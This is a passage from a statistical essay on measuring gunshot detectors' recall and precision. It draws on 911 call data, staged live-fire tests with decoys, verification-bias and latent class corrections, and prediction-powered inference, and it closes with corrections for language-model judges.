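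The same data look very different if the calls are taken as the truth. On the remaining days there were 5,520 alerts, which at 0.124 calls each would account for about 690 calls. But residents made 4,037 calls about gunshots on those days, so about five-sixths had no apparent connection to an alert. That doesn't mean the detector missed five-sixths of Washington's gunfire, because some callers heard fireworks, some reported the same shots and some were probably out of the sensors' range. Concluding that residents fail to report seven-eighths of gunfire requires a similar assumption, that the alerts are the truth.

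Carr and Doleac mainly wanted to measure changes in gun violence, and the alerts may be good enough for that. If the share of false alerts stays constant, a fall in alerts still indicates a fall in gunfire. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) similarly treat alerts in Minneapolis as "the universe of gunshot crimes" to study how police shootings affect gun violence and its reporting. A constant error distorts estimates of the fraction of gunfire that goes unreported much more than it distorts estimates of change.

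SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* presents the figure without this caveat. It attributes the figure to "independent research from the Brookings Institution" and applies it to "American cities", though the 911 data came from one city. The researchers were independent, but they measured gunfire with the company's own product. They assumed that alerts without a 911 call were real gunfire, so using their result to show this is circular. Under that assumption, false alerts also lower the apparent reporting rate, which makes the detector look more necessary.

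### Fewer calls in Detroit

Both sides of Detroit's 2026 debate over renewing its ShotSpotter contract used the number of 911 calls. SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit’s Gunshot Detection Debate*, a reply to Michigan Advance's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026), states that about 90 percent of gunfire in Detroit draws no 911 call, but gives no source for the number.

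In *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, a brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School, Blake (2026) argues against renewing ShotSpotter. He cites a multi-university study estimating that the system cut weekly 911 calls about gunshots by 42.1 percent. Calls began to rise again the following year. Blake concludes that residents had stopped reporting gunfire, and that a year after installation the system was alerting police to no more gunfire than residents were.

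The first conclusion is plausible, though a count of calls cannot by itself distinguish less reporting from less gunfire. The second doesn't follow. Blake notes that there is no estimate of the true number of gunshots, and a rise in calls does not show whether the alerts concern the same shootings as the calls. The Police Foundation had the same problem in Wilmington, Delaware. The system increased the number of gunshot reports that police had to answer, but the evaluators did not know whether the extra reports were previously unknown gunfire, false alerts or both.

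If the detector did discourage calls, the company's own product would have caused some of the underreporting it cites. If the amount of gunfire stayed the same, a 42 percent drop in calls would lower a 50 percent reporting rate to 29 percent. The evidence from Durham is weaker. Calls fell by 11.8 percent in the sensor area and 2.1 percent elsewhere, but that difference could reflect different trends in gunfire.

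A general drop in calls doesn't necessarily distort an estimate of recall. If residents become equally less likely to phone in detected and undetected shots, the number of confirmed, phoned-in shootings (*n*₂) and the number of those that also triggered alerts (*m*) fall by the same proportion, so *m* ÷ *n*₂ stays the same. Detroit could therefore learn more from this ratio than from the number of calls.

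### Drawing the second list at random

Callers will always notice some shots more than others, but a city could build its second list from a random sample. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, did this for breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta. Hospital reports signaled possible recurrences but contained errors. The researchers drew 200 patients at random from the registry, and specialists reviewed their medical records to establish which of them had really had a recurrence. Since chance alone determined who was in the sample, it was independent of the hospital reports by design. It also showed how often those reports were right. Their estimate is

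*N* = (precision × cases on the first list) + (missed cases found in the sample ÷ sampling rate)

In the invented town with 700 alerts, investigators might monitor a random 5 percent of all street-hours with their own microphones and cameras. They would expect 35 alerts, 25 of them real, and 15 shootings that the detector missed. This gives 25 ÷ 35 × 700 = 500 detected shootings and 15 ÷ 0.05 = 300 missed ones, which add up to the correct total of 800. Loud and quiet shots have the same chance of falling in the sample, so loudness no longer biases the result.

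The sample has to be large because gunfire is rare on any one street. In a small sample, chance could easily determine whether the investigators find 10 missed shootings or 20, and so whether they estimate 200 misses or 400. They also need a way to recognize gunfire with near certainty. Listening to random stretches of the company's own audio would be cheaper, but it could reveal only shots that its microphones recorded and the software or reviewer wrongly dismissed.

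## What can staged tests establish?

In a staged test, testers fire guns and make other noises at recorded times and places, then check which sounds produced an alert. Because they already know which were gunshots, they can calculate recall without waiting for officers to find casings or residents to call 911. The US Justice Department paid for several such trials in the 1990s and 2000s.

### Blanks in Redwood City, no shots in Dallas

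In June 1997, researchers from the University of Cincinnati tested an early version of ShotSpotter, which had eight rooftop sensors covering about a square mile of Redwood City, California. They drew 32 firing locations at random (Mazerolle, Frank and colleagues, 1999, *A Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System*). Residents had reported gunfire at 22 of them in the previous year. At each location, a police officer fired up to four blank rounds. Dispatchers and the maker's technicians knew about the trial, but not where or when the next shots would be fired. The researchers excluded the first location because the maker had known about it in advance.

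| Weapon | Firing events | Detected | Located automatically | Located after a technician adjusted the software | Median location error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 gauge shotgun | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 23.5 feet |
| .38 caliber pistol | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 25 feet |
| MP5 assault rifle | 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 27 feet |
| All | 31 | 24 (77%) | 14 (45%) | 12 (39%) | 25 feet |

According to the report's summary, the system located 84 percent of the test shots, which is the sum of the two location columns. Without a technician on hand to adjust the software, police would have had a location for 45 percent.

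The researchers also made changes during the trial that favored the system. When a sensor failed, they postponed shots until it was working again, so the results are for a working network. At five locations they replaced the rifle with a pistol or shotgun, partly because the system was worst at detecting the rifle. They write that this greatly helped the detection rate, but the effect was probably small. At the rates in the table, the original mix of weapons would have given about 74 percent instead of 77.

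The system missed 2 of 21 events in places where residents had reported gunfire and 4 of 10 in places where they had not. The samples are small, but they are consistent with the suspicion that the sensors tend to detect the same shots that people report.

The trial produced no false positive rate, because a city ordinance prohibited the firecrackers that the researchers had planned to use as decoys. Another weakness is that the trial used blanks, which sound somewhat different from live rounds. In a Justice Department summary, *Random Gunfire Problems and Gunshot Detection Systems*, Mazerolle, Watkins and colleagues (1999) predict that the system would detect significantly more than 80 percent of live gunfire. That may be right, but the Redwood City trial did not test it with live rounds.

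A rival system called SECURES ran in Dallas for two months in late 1996. The same team wanted to test it with blanks and one-inch firecrackers, but the police chief refused (Mazerolle, Frank and colleagues, 1999, *A Field Evaluation of the System for the Effective Control*). They considered posting a listener on the street instead, but gunfire was too infrequent, the listener might mishear it, and the job was dangerous. For six days officers wrote reports on the alerts they answered. They found a likely cause in one of 21 incidents, in which juveniles were setting off small fireworks directly under a sensor. The researchers also compared alerts with 911 calls and found a matching call for 23 of 215 alerts. They concluded that either residents reported very little gunfire or the system sent a great many false alerts, and that they could not tell which without test shots.

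The Justice Department summary nonetheless lists among its key findings that residents report 23 percent of gunfire. The researchers first estimated that there were 169 shots, using the 151 alerts that police had answered and the maker's claim, based on its own firing-range tests, that the system detects 88 percent of shots. They then divided the 39 calls that police had answered by 169. Like Carr and Doleac's 12 percent for Washington, the 23 percent figure is too low if some of the alerts were false.

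### Live rounds and decoys in Virginia

Ten years later, a newer version of SECURES underwent the kind of test that Dallas had refused. *Draft Technical Report For SECURES Demonstration in Hampton and Newport News, Virginia* (Litch and Orrison, 2008) describes the test. Litch and Orrison worked for the maker, Planning Systems, but their report includes an independent assessment by the Center for Society, Law and Justice at Texas State University. In the fall of 2006, the center's researchers had police fire live rounds into bullet traps at 11 places in Newport News and 6 in Hampton. The researchers chose sites at varying distances from sensors and buildings and did not tell the maker the locations. They also made decoy noises.

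| Sound | Newport News: number | Set off an alert | Hampton: number | Set off an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns, 9 mm and larger | 66 | 24% | 54 | 100% |
| .22 caliber handgun | not tested | | 18 | 33% |
| Bottle rockets | 22 | 50% | 12 | 75% |
| Firecrackers | 22 | 0% | 14 | 36% |
| Hammer on a metal chair | 11 | 0% | not tested | |
| Balloons popped | not tested | | 12 | 0% |

In Hampton, the system usually located the shot to within 10 feet. In Newport News, it was more likely to report a bottle rocket than a pistol, apparently because radio interference from a nearby shipyard kept many of the sensors' messages from reaching the receiver. Police had been answering the system's alerts since July 2005, and city officials did not know how serious the problem was until the test.

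The maker had run its own test in Newport News in May 2005, and the system located 8 of 9 shots. If it had been detecting only 24 percent of shots at the time, the chance of a score that high would have been less than one in a thousand. The result was probably accurate for that day but a very poor guide to the system's performance over the following year. The assessors recommend constant testing because a city that sees fewer alerts cannot otherwise tell whether there is less gunfire or the system has stopped detecting it.

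The Hampton trial also measured how recall and false alarms depend on the detector's settings. The system normally sent an alert if at least four sensors had registered a sound. The assessors worked out what would have happened with a stricter rule, using 77 gunshots (including the .22s) and 26 fireworks:

| Sensors required | Gunshots reported | Fireworks reported | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 54% | 1.6 |
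| 6 | 69% | 19% | 3.6 |
| 8 | 52% | 8% | 6.8 |
| 10 | 27% | 0% | cannot be calculated |

By the assessors' own numbers, Hampton would have had to miss 73 percent of the gunshots to screen out every firework. This contradicts the report's executive summary, which says police could reduce false positives to near zero with a "relative small loss in true positives".

The last column is recall divided by the false positive rate for fireworks. At the normal setting, an alert multiplied the odds that a sound was a gunshot rather than a firework by only 1.6, so it was weak evidence wherever fireworks were common. Police records from Hampton are consistent with this. Over six months, officers found evidence of gunfire after 23 of 84 alerts and attributed 42 others to a different cause. None of those 42 had a matching 911 call. A system that detects every shot from a larger handgun in a test can still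 send police to many fireworks. These figures don't carry over to ShotSpotter, which uses different software and has human reviewers, but no comparable trial of ShotSpotter with decoys has been published.

### What the Pittsburgh test measured

Police in Pittsburgh carried out a larger live-fire test in December 2018. According to a published analysis by Calhoun and colleagues, ShotSpotter employees who disclose that they own stakes in the company, officers fired 324 rounds from nine positions, using 9 mm, .40 and .45 caliber handguns. They fired single shots and bursts of three, for a total of 162 incidents. The system detected all of the incidents in real time and placed 96.9 percent within 25 meters.

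The paper's best-known result, that 96 percent of shots can be located to within 15 meters, comes from a simulation run after the test. To estimate how a sparser network would have performed, the simulation repeatedly picked sensors at random from those that had detected each shot and recalculated the location. The exact figure was 96.3 percent with six sensors, so it applies only to shots that at least six sensors pick up clearly, not to all gunfire. The test conditions were also good, with still night air, bare trees and an unusually dense network. According to the paper, the simulation is less suitable for predicting detection rates in wind, rain or traffic noise.

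The Pittsburgh test measured how well the system located gunshots. The published results include no fireworks or other decoys, so a system that classified every loud bang as a gunshot would have scored just as well. The 96 percent result therefore does not support the company's 97 percent accuracy figure.

Calhoun and colleagues write that the company routinely tests its networks before police start using them. But the company said in 2021 that it had done no live-fire testing in any Chicago police district. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the routine tests there involved no guns.

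### Do test shots resemble real ones?

A staged test gives the recall for the shots that the testers fired. Real gunfire may include more of the kinds that a system finds difficult. In Hampton, recall was 100 percent for larger handguns and 33 percent for the .22, and overall recall depends on how common each is:

overall recall = (share of larger handguns × 100%) + (share of .22s × 33%)

The testers' mix gave 84 percent. If half the gunfire in a city came from .22s, the figure would be 67 percent, with no change in the system. The figure would also change with location, weather and the number of rounds. Officers in these trials fired in the open into a bullet trap, whereas some real shooters fire from a car or a porch. A city can correct for such differences only if it has tested each kind of shot and knows roughly how common each kind is.

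Some tests use no gun. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (2026) describes trials of a new system with a high-quality loudspeaker instead. The paper acknowledges that a loudspeaker doesn't reproduce a bullet's shock wave or the way a muzzle blast is louder in some directions than others. Such a trial is useful for checking the software but is weak evidence about recall on a street.

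People may also behave differently during a test. A reviewer who knows that police are firing test rounds has reason to expect gunfire, and is likely to listen more carefully and accept doubtful sounds. Both changes would raise recall, but accepting doubtful sounds would also produce more false alerts, which would go unnoticed in a test without decoys.

Ordinary city noise is the hardest thing to stage. Testers can set off fireworks and pop balloons, but the Virginia assessors point out that these are only a small fraction of the sounds that might fool a system. To predict the number of false alerts, a city would also have to find out how many firecrackers people set off.

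### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a system detects every shot in a test. Its miss rate could still be well above zero, because a system that misses a few shots in a hundred will often get through a short test without missing any. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

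*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

If a detector misses nothing in *n* trials, its miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Sixty shots without a miss still allow a miss rate of 5 percent, and lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 300. Hampton's 54 detections out of 54 allow a miss rate of a little over 5 percent. The rule also applies to false alarms. None of the 12 balloons in Hampton set off an alert, but the true false-alarm rate for balloons could be more than 20 percent.

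The trials have to be independent, but shots from the same spot are not independent. If a building blocks the sound of one shot, it will probably block the sound of others fired from there. Treating Pittsburgh's 162 incidents as independent gives an upper limit of about 2 percent for the miss rate. But if detection depended entirely on where the shooter stood, the test would amount to nine trials, one for each location, and the limit would be 28 percent (using the exact formula, since 3/*n* is less accurate for so few trials). The correct limit is presumably somewhere in between. Testers with 300 rounds would learn more from firing one at each of 300 places than from firing 36 at each of nine.

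### Known cases hidden in ordinary work

Airports test their X-ray screeners unannounced with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag. The software then reveals that the weapon was artificial and records whether the screener caught it. Over thousands of bags, this measures each screener's recall under normal conditions, including at the end of a long shift. Screeners know that the software does this, but not which bags it has altered, so they can't try harder only on the test images.

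This method tests the screener but not the X-ray machine, because the picture goes in after the scan. Screeners may also learn to recognize the stock pictures. The added weapons also make threats appear more often than they otherwise would. Experiments on visual search have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so screeners who regularly see fake weapons may be more alert than they would be without them.

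Airports also have an easier time with false alarms, because staff can open a suspicious bag and look. Nobody can open a bang.

The same approach would work for the people who review gunshot recordings. An outside tester could slip recordings of known origin into their queue, some of gunfire and some of fireworks, and stop any resulting alert before it reached the police. Calhoun and colleagues have already published recordings of the Pittsburgh shots. Recordings from staged tests would also help to train the software, which, they write, learned from sounds that human reviewers had labeled, with some of the labels probably wrong. Inserting recordings would test only the reviewer, though, and shots that never reached enough microphones would not be in the queue. (Planted cases can test AI misbehavior monitors in a similar way.)

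### A test of both kinds of error

No published trial of a gunshot detector has combined live rounds, decoys, many locations and reviewers who don't know that a test is happening. A city could do this over several months. An independent team would pick 300 places and times at random from the whole coverage area, including bad weather and streets with no history of reported gunfire. At each one, a police officer would fire into a bullet trap. The team would also pick the weapon and number of rounds at random, in proportions that match the guns and casings police recover. At another 300 places and times, the team would set off firecrackers, bottle rockets and other decoys. The team should include shots from cars and doorways but score them separately, so that the city could calculate recall both for all gunfire and for the gunfire the company promises to detect.

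The company and its reviewers would not know the schedule. One supervisor in the police dispatch center would know it and hold back the patrol cars once the system had logged an alert. This is necessary because officers who believe they are driving to a shooting may stop or search someone nearby. If several companies had sensors on the same streets, as Chicago planned before it halted its pilot, the same 600 sounds would test all of their systems.

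If the system detected 240 of the 300 shots, its recall would be 80 percent, plus or minus about 5 percentage points. If 30 of the 300 decoys set off alerts, the false positive rate for decoys would be 10 percent, plus or minus 3 or 4 points.

Staged tests could also help estimate how often a detector mistakes ordinary city noise for gunfire, if the city counted 911 calls about the test shots. Redwood City warned residents about the shooting beforehand so that they wouldn't call. If a city gave only a general notice that tests would take place sometime that year, it could measure what share of the test shots people reported. It could then estimate precision using that measurement instead of a guess about unreported gunfire. New York's precision in June 2023, for example, could have been 38 percent or close to 100, depending on how much gunfire residents report.

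Such an estimate assumes that people respond to test shots as they do to real ones, and that few calls that match an alert are about fireworks. The general notice might discourage some calls, which would make the detector look more precise than it is. Unannounced gunfire would frighten people, so a city might reasonably decide to fire fewer shots and accept a wider margin of error.

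## What can statistics recover when no label is fully trusted?

Staged tests cover only the sounds that testers think to make, and they are too disruptive to run every month. Records from routine use accumulate without extra effort, but many of their labels are missing or doubtful. Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests, because the definitive examination is often a biopsy, which doctors seldom order after a normal screening result. The researchers' statistical methods use assumptions in place of the missing truth, and some of those assumptions suit gunfire much better than others.

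### Checking a random sample of ignored sounds

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 sounds and sends alerts for 200 of them. Investigators check every alert and find that 100 were gunfire. They also check 490 of the 9,800 ignored sounds, chosen at random, and find 5 gunshots.

The detector caught 100 gunshots. The investigators checked one in twenty of the sounds it ignored and found 5 gunshots, which represent about 100 missed gunshots in total. The detector therefore caught about 100 of 200, a recall of about 50 percent. Counting only the checked cases would give 100 of 105, or 95 percent.

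The 95 percent figure suffers from verification bias, the distortion that arises when the cases checked are not a fair sample of all cases. The usual remedy is a correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983. With *A* alerts and *I* ignored sounds, it is

recall = *aA* ÷ (*aA* + *mI*)

where *a* is the share of checked alerts that were real and *m* is the share of checked ignored sounds that were real.

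*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a medical example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Most of those with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but only 40 of the 400 with normal scans do. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan appears to catch 91 percent of cancers and to clear 58 percent of healthy people. After correcting for the patients who had no biopsy, the estimates become 57 percent and 91 percent.

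The correction assumes that the detector's result alone determines a case's chance of being checked. Random sampling guarantees this, but a city's existing records violate it badly, because police check an ignored sound only if somebody calls or gets hurt. In Durham, police found evidence of a shooting after 28 percent of the 911 reports that had no matching alert. Applying that share to 10,000 ignored sounds would give 2,800 missed shootings, which is far too many, because people don't call 911 about harmless sounds like slammed doors. Even a slight preference for checking real cases biases the estimates. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) simulated reviewers whose odds of checking a missed case were 1.2 times their odds of checking a harmless one, and the estimates of recall came out too low.

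A random sample has a different weakness, because its estimate of recall depends on very few missed events. In the example, the sample could easily have contained 2 or 10 gunshots by chance instead of 5, and the 95 percent confidence interval for recall runs from about 30 to 75 percent. Cronin and Vickers show that finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the scan's corrected recall from 77 to 87 percent. They also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100 percent because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered that figure to 70 percent.

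Tang and colleagues measured this uncertainty directly while testing an algorithm that searches hospital records for breast cancer recurrences. Reviewers had read every patient's chart, so the team knew that the algorithm's true recall for recurrences within three years was 63 percent. To see how well sampling would have estimated that figure, they repeatedly drew random samples of 125 charts from the patients whom the algorithm had cleared. The middle 95 percent of their estimates ranged from 45 to 87 percent. The average estimate was slightly too high, at about 66 percent, but a hospital that drew only one sample could have been much further off.

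If a sample contains no misses, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how many there are in the whole set. Finding no gunshots among 490 ignored sounds would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that there were fewer than about 60 among all 9,800. Recall would then be at least 63 percent, whereas the formula gives 100 percent.

Investigators can sometimes get a more precise estimate from the same effort by checking doubtful cases more often. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this to measure how much rule-breaking content a platform's moderators miss. A classifier sorts the visible comments into groups by how suspicious they look, and people read a random sample from each group. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people decide every sampled case. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches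 police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, also over-samples the reports its model was unsure about. It then weights each checked report by one divided by its chance of selection.

Checking the riskier groups more often may help only a little. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, it reduced the typical error by about 4 percent when the risk score was informative. In the real hospital data, it brought no consistent improvement.

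All of this assumes that the check is correct, and for rare events, even a very accurate check may not be good enough. Suppose the investigators in the example wrongly label 1 percent of harmless sounds as gunfire. Their sample of 490 sounds contained 485 harmless ones, so they would count about 5 of those as missed gunshots, in addition to the 5 real ones. When scaled up from the sample, the estimated number of misses would double, and estimated recall would fall from 50 percent to about a third.

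The opposite mistake distorts estimated recall less. If the investigators recognize only half of the real gunshots the detector caught and half of those it missed, both numbers in the recall calculation halve and estimated recall stays at 50 percent, but estimated precision drops from 50 to 25 percent. If the shots the detector missed are also harder for the investigators to recognize, perhaps because they are quieter, estimated recall will be too high.

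### Correcting for known errors

If investigators know how often a test errs in each direction, they can correct a count for its mistakes. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which warns that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Their formula uses the medical terms sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate:

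true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula follows from counting true and false positives. A test flags a share of the real cases equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the harmless ones equal to one minus its specificity. Adding these positives and dividing by the number tested gives the observed rate, and solving for the true rate gives the formula.

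Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 reports 2 percent of all sounds as gunfire. The share that really is gunfire depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated share that is gunfire | Precision this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.5% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 1.3% | 51% |
| 0.98 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | −1.3% | impossible |

With a specificity of 0.98, false alarms alone would account for every report. Changing the assumed specificity by one percentage point is therefore enough to turn a detector that is right half the time into one that is never right. The negative figure in the last row means that either the assumed specificity is too low or the observed rate is unusually low by chance. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to software for these calculations, warns about such impossible results and that exact values for sensitivity and specificity are very hard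 to obtain.

Measuring a specificity of 0.99 to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 harmless sounds of known origin. A staged test with 300 decoys is far too small. Decoys are also the wrong sounds to use, because the formula requires the false positive rate for everything the detector hears, and testers choose decoys because they sound like gunfire.

The correction is more practical when the imperfect test is the police search and the cases are alerts. The earlier formula for precision, (*c* − *e*) ÷ (*s* − *e*), is the Rogan-Gladen formula in different notation. Here *c* is the share of all alerts that police confirm, and *s* and *e* are the shares of real and false alerts that they confirm. Gunfire is not rare among alerts, so a small error in *e* no longer dominates the estimate.

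Small errors in the inputs can still change the estimate a lot because searches find so little. The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one no better than chance, and dividing by a small *J* magnifies those errors. In the earlier New York example, with *s* at 25 percent and *e* at 5 percent, *J* is only 0.2. The estimated precision there is 40 percent, but it would be 53 percent if *s* were 20 percent and 32 percent if *s* were 30 percent.

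### Estimating errors from agreement

Rogan and Gladen's formula needs error rates that somebody has already measured. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that one can sometimes calculate the error rates of two tests without knowing who is ill. Their method is called a latent class model because it sorts cases into classes, such as ill and healthy, that nobody observes directly.

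They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, in 555 people from a school district, where the disease was rare, and 1,322 people from a study at a sanatorium, where it was common. In each group, a person could test positive on both tests, on Mantoux only, on Tine only or on neither. The shares of people with each of these four results must add up to 100 percent, so any three determine the fourth. Each group therefore supplies three independent numbers, and the two groups together supply six.

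There are also six unknowns: the share of people with tuberculosis in each group, and the sensitivity and false positive rate of each test. Each observed share gives an equation. If *t* is the share who are ill, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the sensitivities and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the false positive rates, the equation for two positive results is

share positive on both = *t* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ + (1 − *t*) × *f*₁ × *f*₂

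The six equations can be solved for the six unknowns if the disease is more common in one group than in the other. If it is equally common in both, the second group adds no new information and infinitely many solutions fit. Even when the rates differ, there are always two solutions, because swapping "ill" and "healthy" throughout fits the data equally well. Choosing between them requires an outside assumption, usually that at least one of the tests is better than chance.

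Hui and Walter estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4 percent of cases and Tine 3.1 percent. They could check these estimates against 362 patients from the sanatorium study whose tuberculosis had been proven by laboratory culture. Mantoux had missed 3.0 percent of those patients and Tine 3.3 percent. The agreement is impressive, but this was an easy case because both tests were already very accurate and the two groups were very different.

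### When loudness breaks the model

Multiplying *r*₁ by *r*₂ in that equation is valid only if the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that, for a given true state, an error by one test doesn't change the probability of an error by the other. Hui and Walter thought this assumption reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but it isn't obvious that it holds for their own two skin tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, a simulation study, explains that the assumption often fails because tests work in similar ways or because they all detect severe cases more easily.

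For gunfire, loudness plays the part of severity. The invented town in the section on missed gunfire had 800 shootings, half of them loud and half quiet. The detector caught 62.5 percent and residents phoned in 50 percent, but both mostly noticed the loud ones. Now put 800 such shootings in each of two districts, among 800 harmless bangs in district A and 7,200 in district B. Suppose that the detector and the residents each mistake 10 percent of the harmless bangs for gunfire, independently of each other:

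| | Alert and call | Alert only | Call only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 324 | 256 | 156 | 864 | 1,600 |
| District B | 388 | 832 | 732 | 6,048 | 8,000 |

An analyst who sees only these counts and assumes conditional independence gets the following results:

| | Truth | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's recall | 62.5% | 83% |
| Residents' recall | 50% | 66% |
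| False positive rate of each | 10% | 10% |
| Shootings in each district | 800 | 574 |

The model overestimates the accuracy of both the detector and the residents because it treats their agreement on loud shots as evidence of accuracy. It also underestimates the number of shootings by more than a quarter. Yet it reproduces all eight counts in the first table exactly, so no test of fit could reveal these errors. A model that distinguishes loud shots from quiet ones would also reproduce the counts exactly, but it would estimate the detector's recall at 62.5 percent.

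Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that this danger is general. When analysts assume the wrong kind of dependence between tests, their estimates of accuracy can be biased. With few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish between the models, so two analysts could publish different error rates for the same detector and be unable to tell from the data which was right.

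A third test adds information, but the estimates still rely on conditional independence. Three tests have eight possible combinations of results, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, so one population is enough. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the solution for three tests and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

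With many sources, analysts often use a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It begins with a guess at the truth, such as the majority vote on each case. It estimates each source's error rates by comparing the source's votes with that guess, then makes a new guess that gives more weight to the sources that seem more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the guesses stop changing. If most of the sources share a mistake, the first guess contains it, and the sources that avoided it look unreliable.

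*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found such shared mistakes among nine AI language models from seven families. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong on 51, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Kohli calculated that they supplied about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. A simple majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the Dawid-Skene method 70.7 percent, though the method did slightly better than the vote on another set. Some of the questions were ambiguous and divided the 100 people too, so part of the measured error is disagreement with a split majority, but that doesn't explain why the models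 departed from the majority on the same questions.

The most effective fix is to establish the truth for some of the cases. Dodd and Albert later studied this approach. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, having the definitive result for even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to how the tests were assumed to depend on each other.

### A few trusted labels and many cheap ones

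A small set of trusted labels can also correct a large set of cheap ones directly, with no model of how their errors arise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this idea. Its simplest form is

estimate = average machine label on the large set + average of (trusted label − machine label) on the small set

Suppose a city has recordings of 10,400 alerts. Acoustic experts who don't work for the company listen to a random 400 and judge that 172, or 43 percent, are gunfire. Software labels 200 of the same recordings, or 50 percent, as gunfire, so it overstates the share by 7 percentage points. It labels 52 percent of the other 10,000 as gunfire. Subtracting 7 points gives an estimated precision of 45 percent for the detector.

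The experts' labels alone would give an estimate of 43 percent, plus or minus 4.9 points. If the software disagreed with the experts on 40 of the 400 recordings, the combined estimate would have a margin of 3.2 points. To get the same margin without the software, the experts would have to listen to more than twice as many recordings.

The estimate remains valid even if the software is biased, because the small set of trusted labels measures the bias and the formula removes it. It also remains valid if the software is useless, but the original method may then give a wider margin of error than the trusted labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the machine labels by a weight estimated from the data. The weight is near one when the software is good and falls toward zero when it is poor, so that the estimate relies almost entirely on the experts' labels.

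The trusted labels must be right and come from a random sample of the same cases. If the experts listened only to alerts from July, when fireworks are common, their correction could be wrong for January. A random check of ignored sounds has the same requirements, so the machine labels add precision without requiring the city to assume much more.

### Correcting language models that grade other models

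Much of the recent work on these corrections concerns language models used as judges. Paying people to grade thousands of AI answers is expensive, so researchers often have another model grade them and report the share it marks correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this share is biased unless the judge is perfect. A judge that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 70 percent of wrong ones overstates a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is below 75 percent and understates it if the true accuracy is above 75 percent.

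They recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction, with error rates measured on answers that people have also graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a typical application. It used a model to decide whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar, and measured the model's errors on 164 pairs with trusted labels. The model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. With three mistakes on 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 99 percent. The study includes this uncertainty in its confidence intervals but also has to assume that the error rates were the same for all 65,704 pairs.

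Which correction is safer depends on how the labeled cases differ from the rest. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if correct answers are more common in one set than in the other. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias if the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets, but it loses that advantage when the labeled cases are chosen at random. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the methods under random selection, and the improved version of prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates.

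Error rates can also change from one model to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading the first model's answers, and its *J* for them was only 0.09, so the correction greatly magnified the mismatch in error rates. The improved prediction-powered method, with separate labels for each model, correctly put the first model ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises researchers to report *J* for each model and to make weaker claims when it is low.

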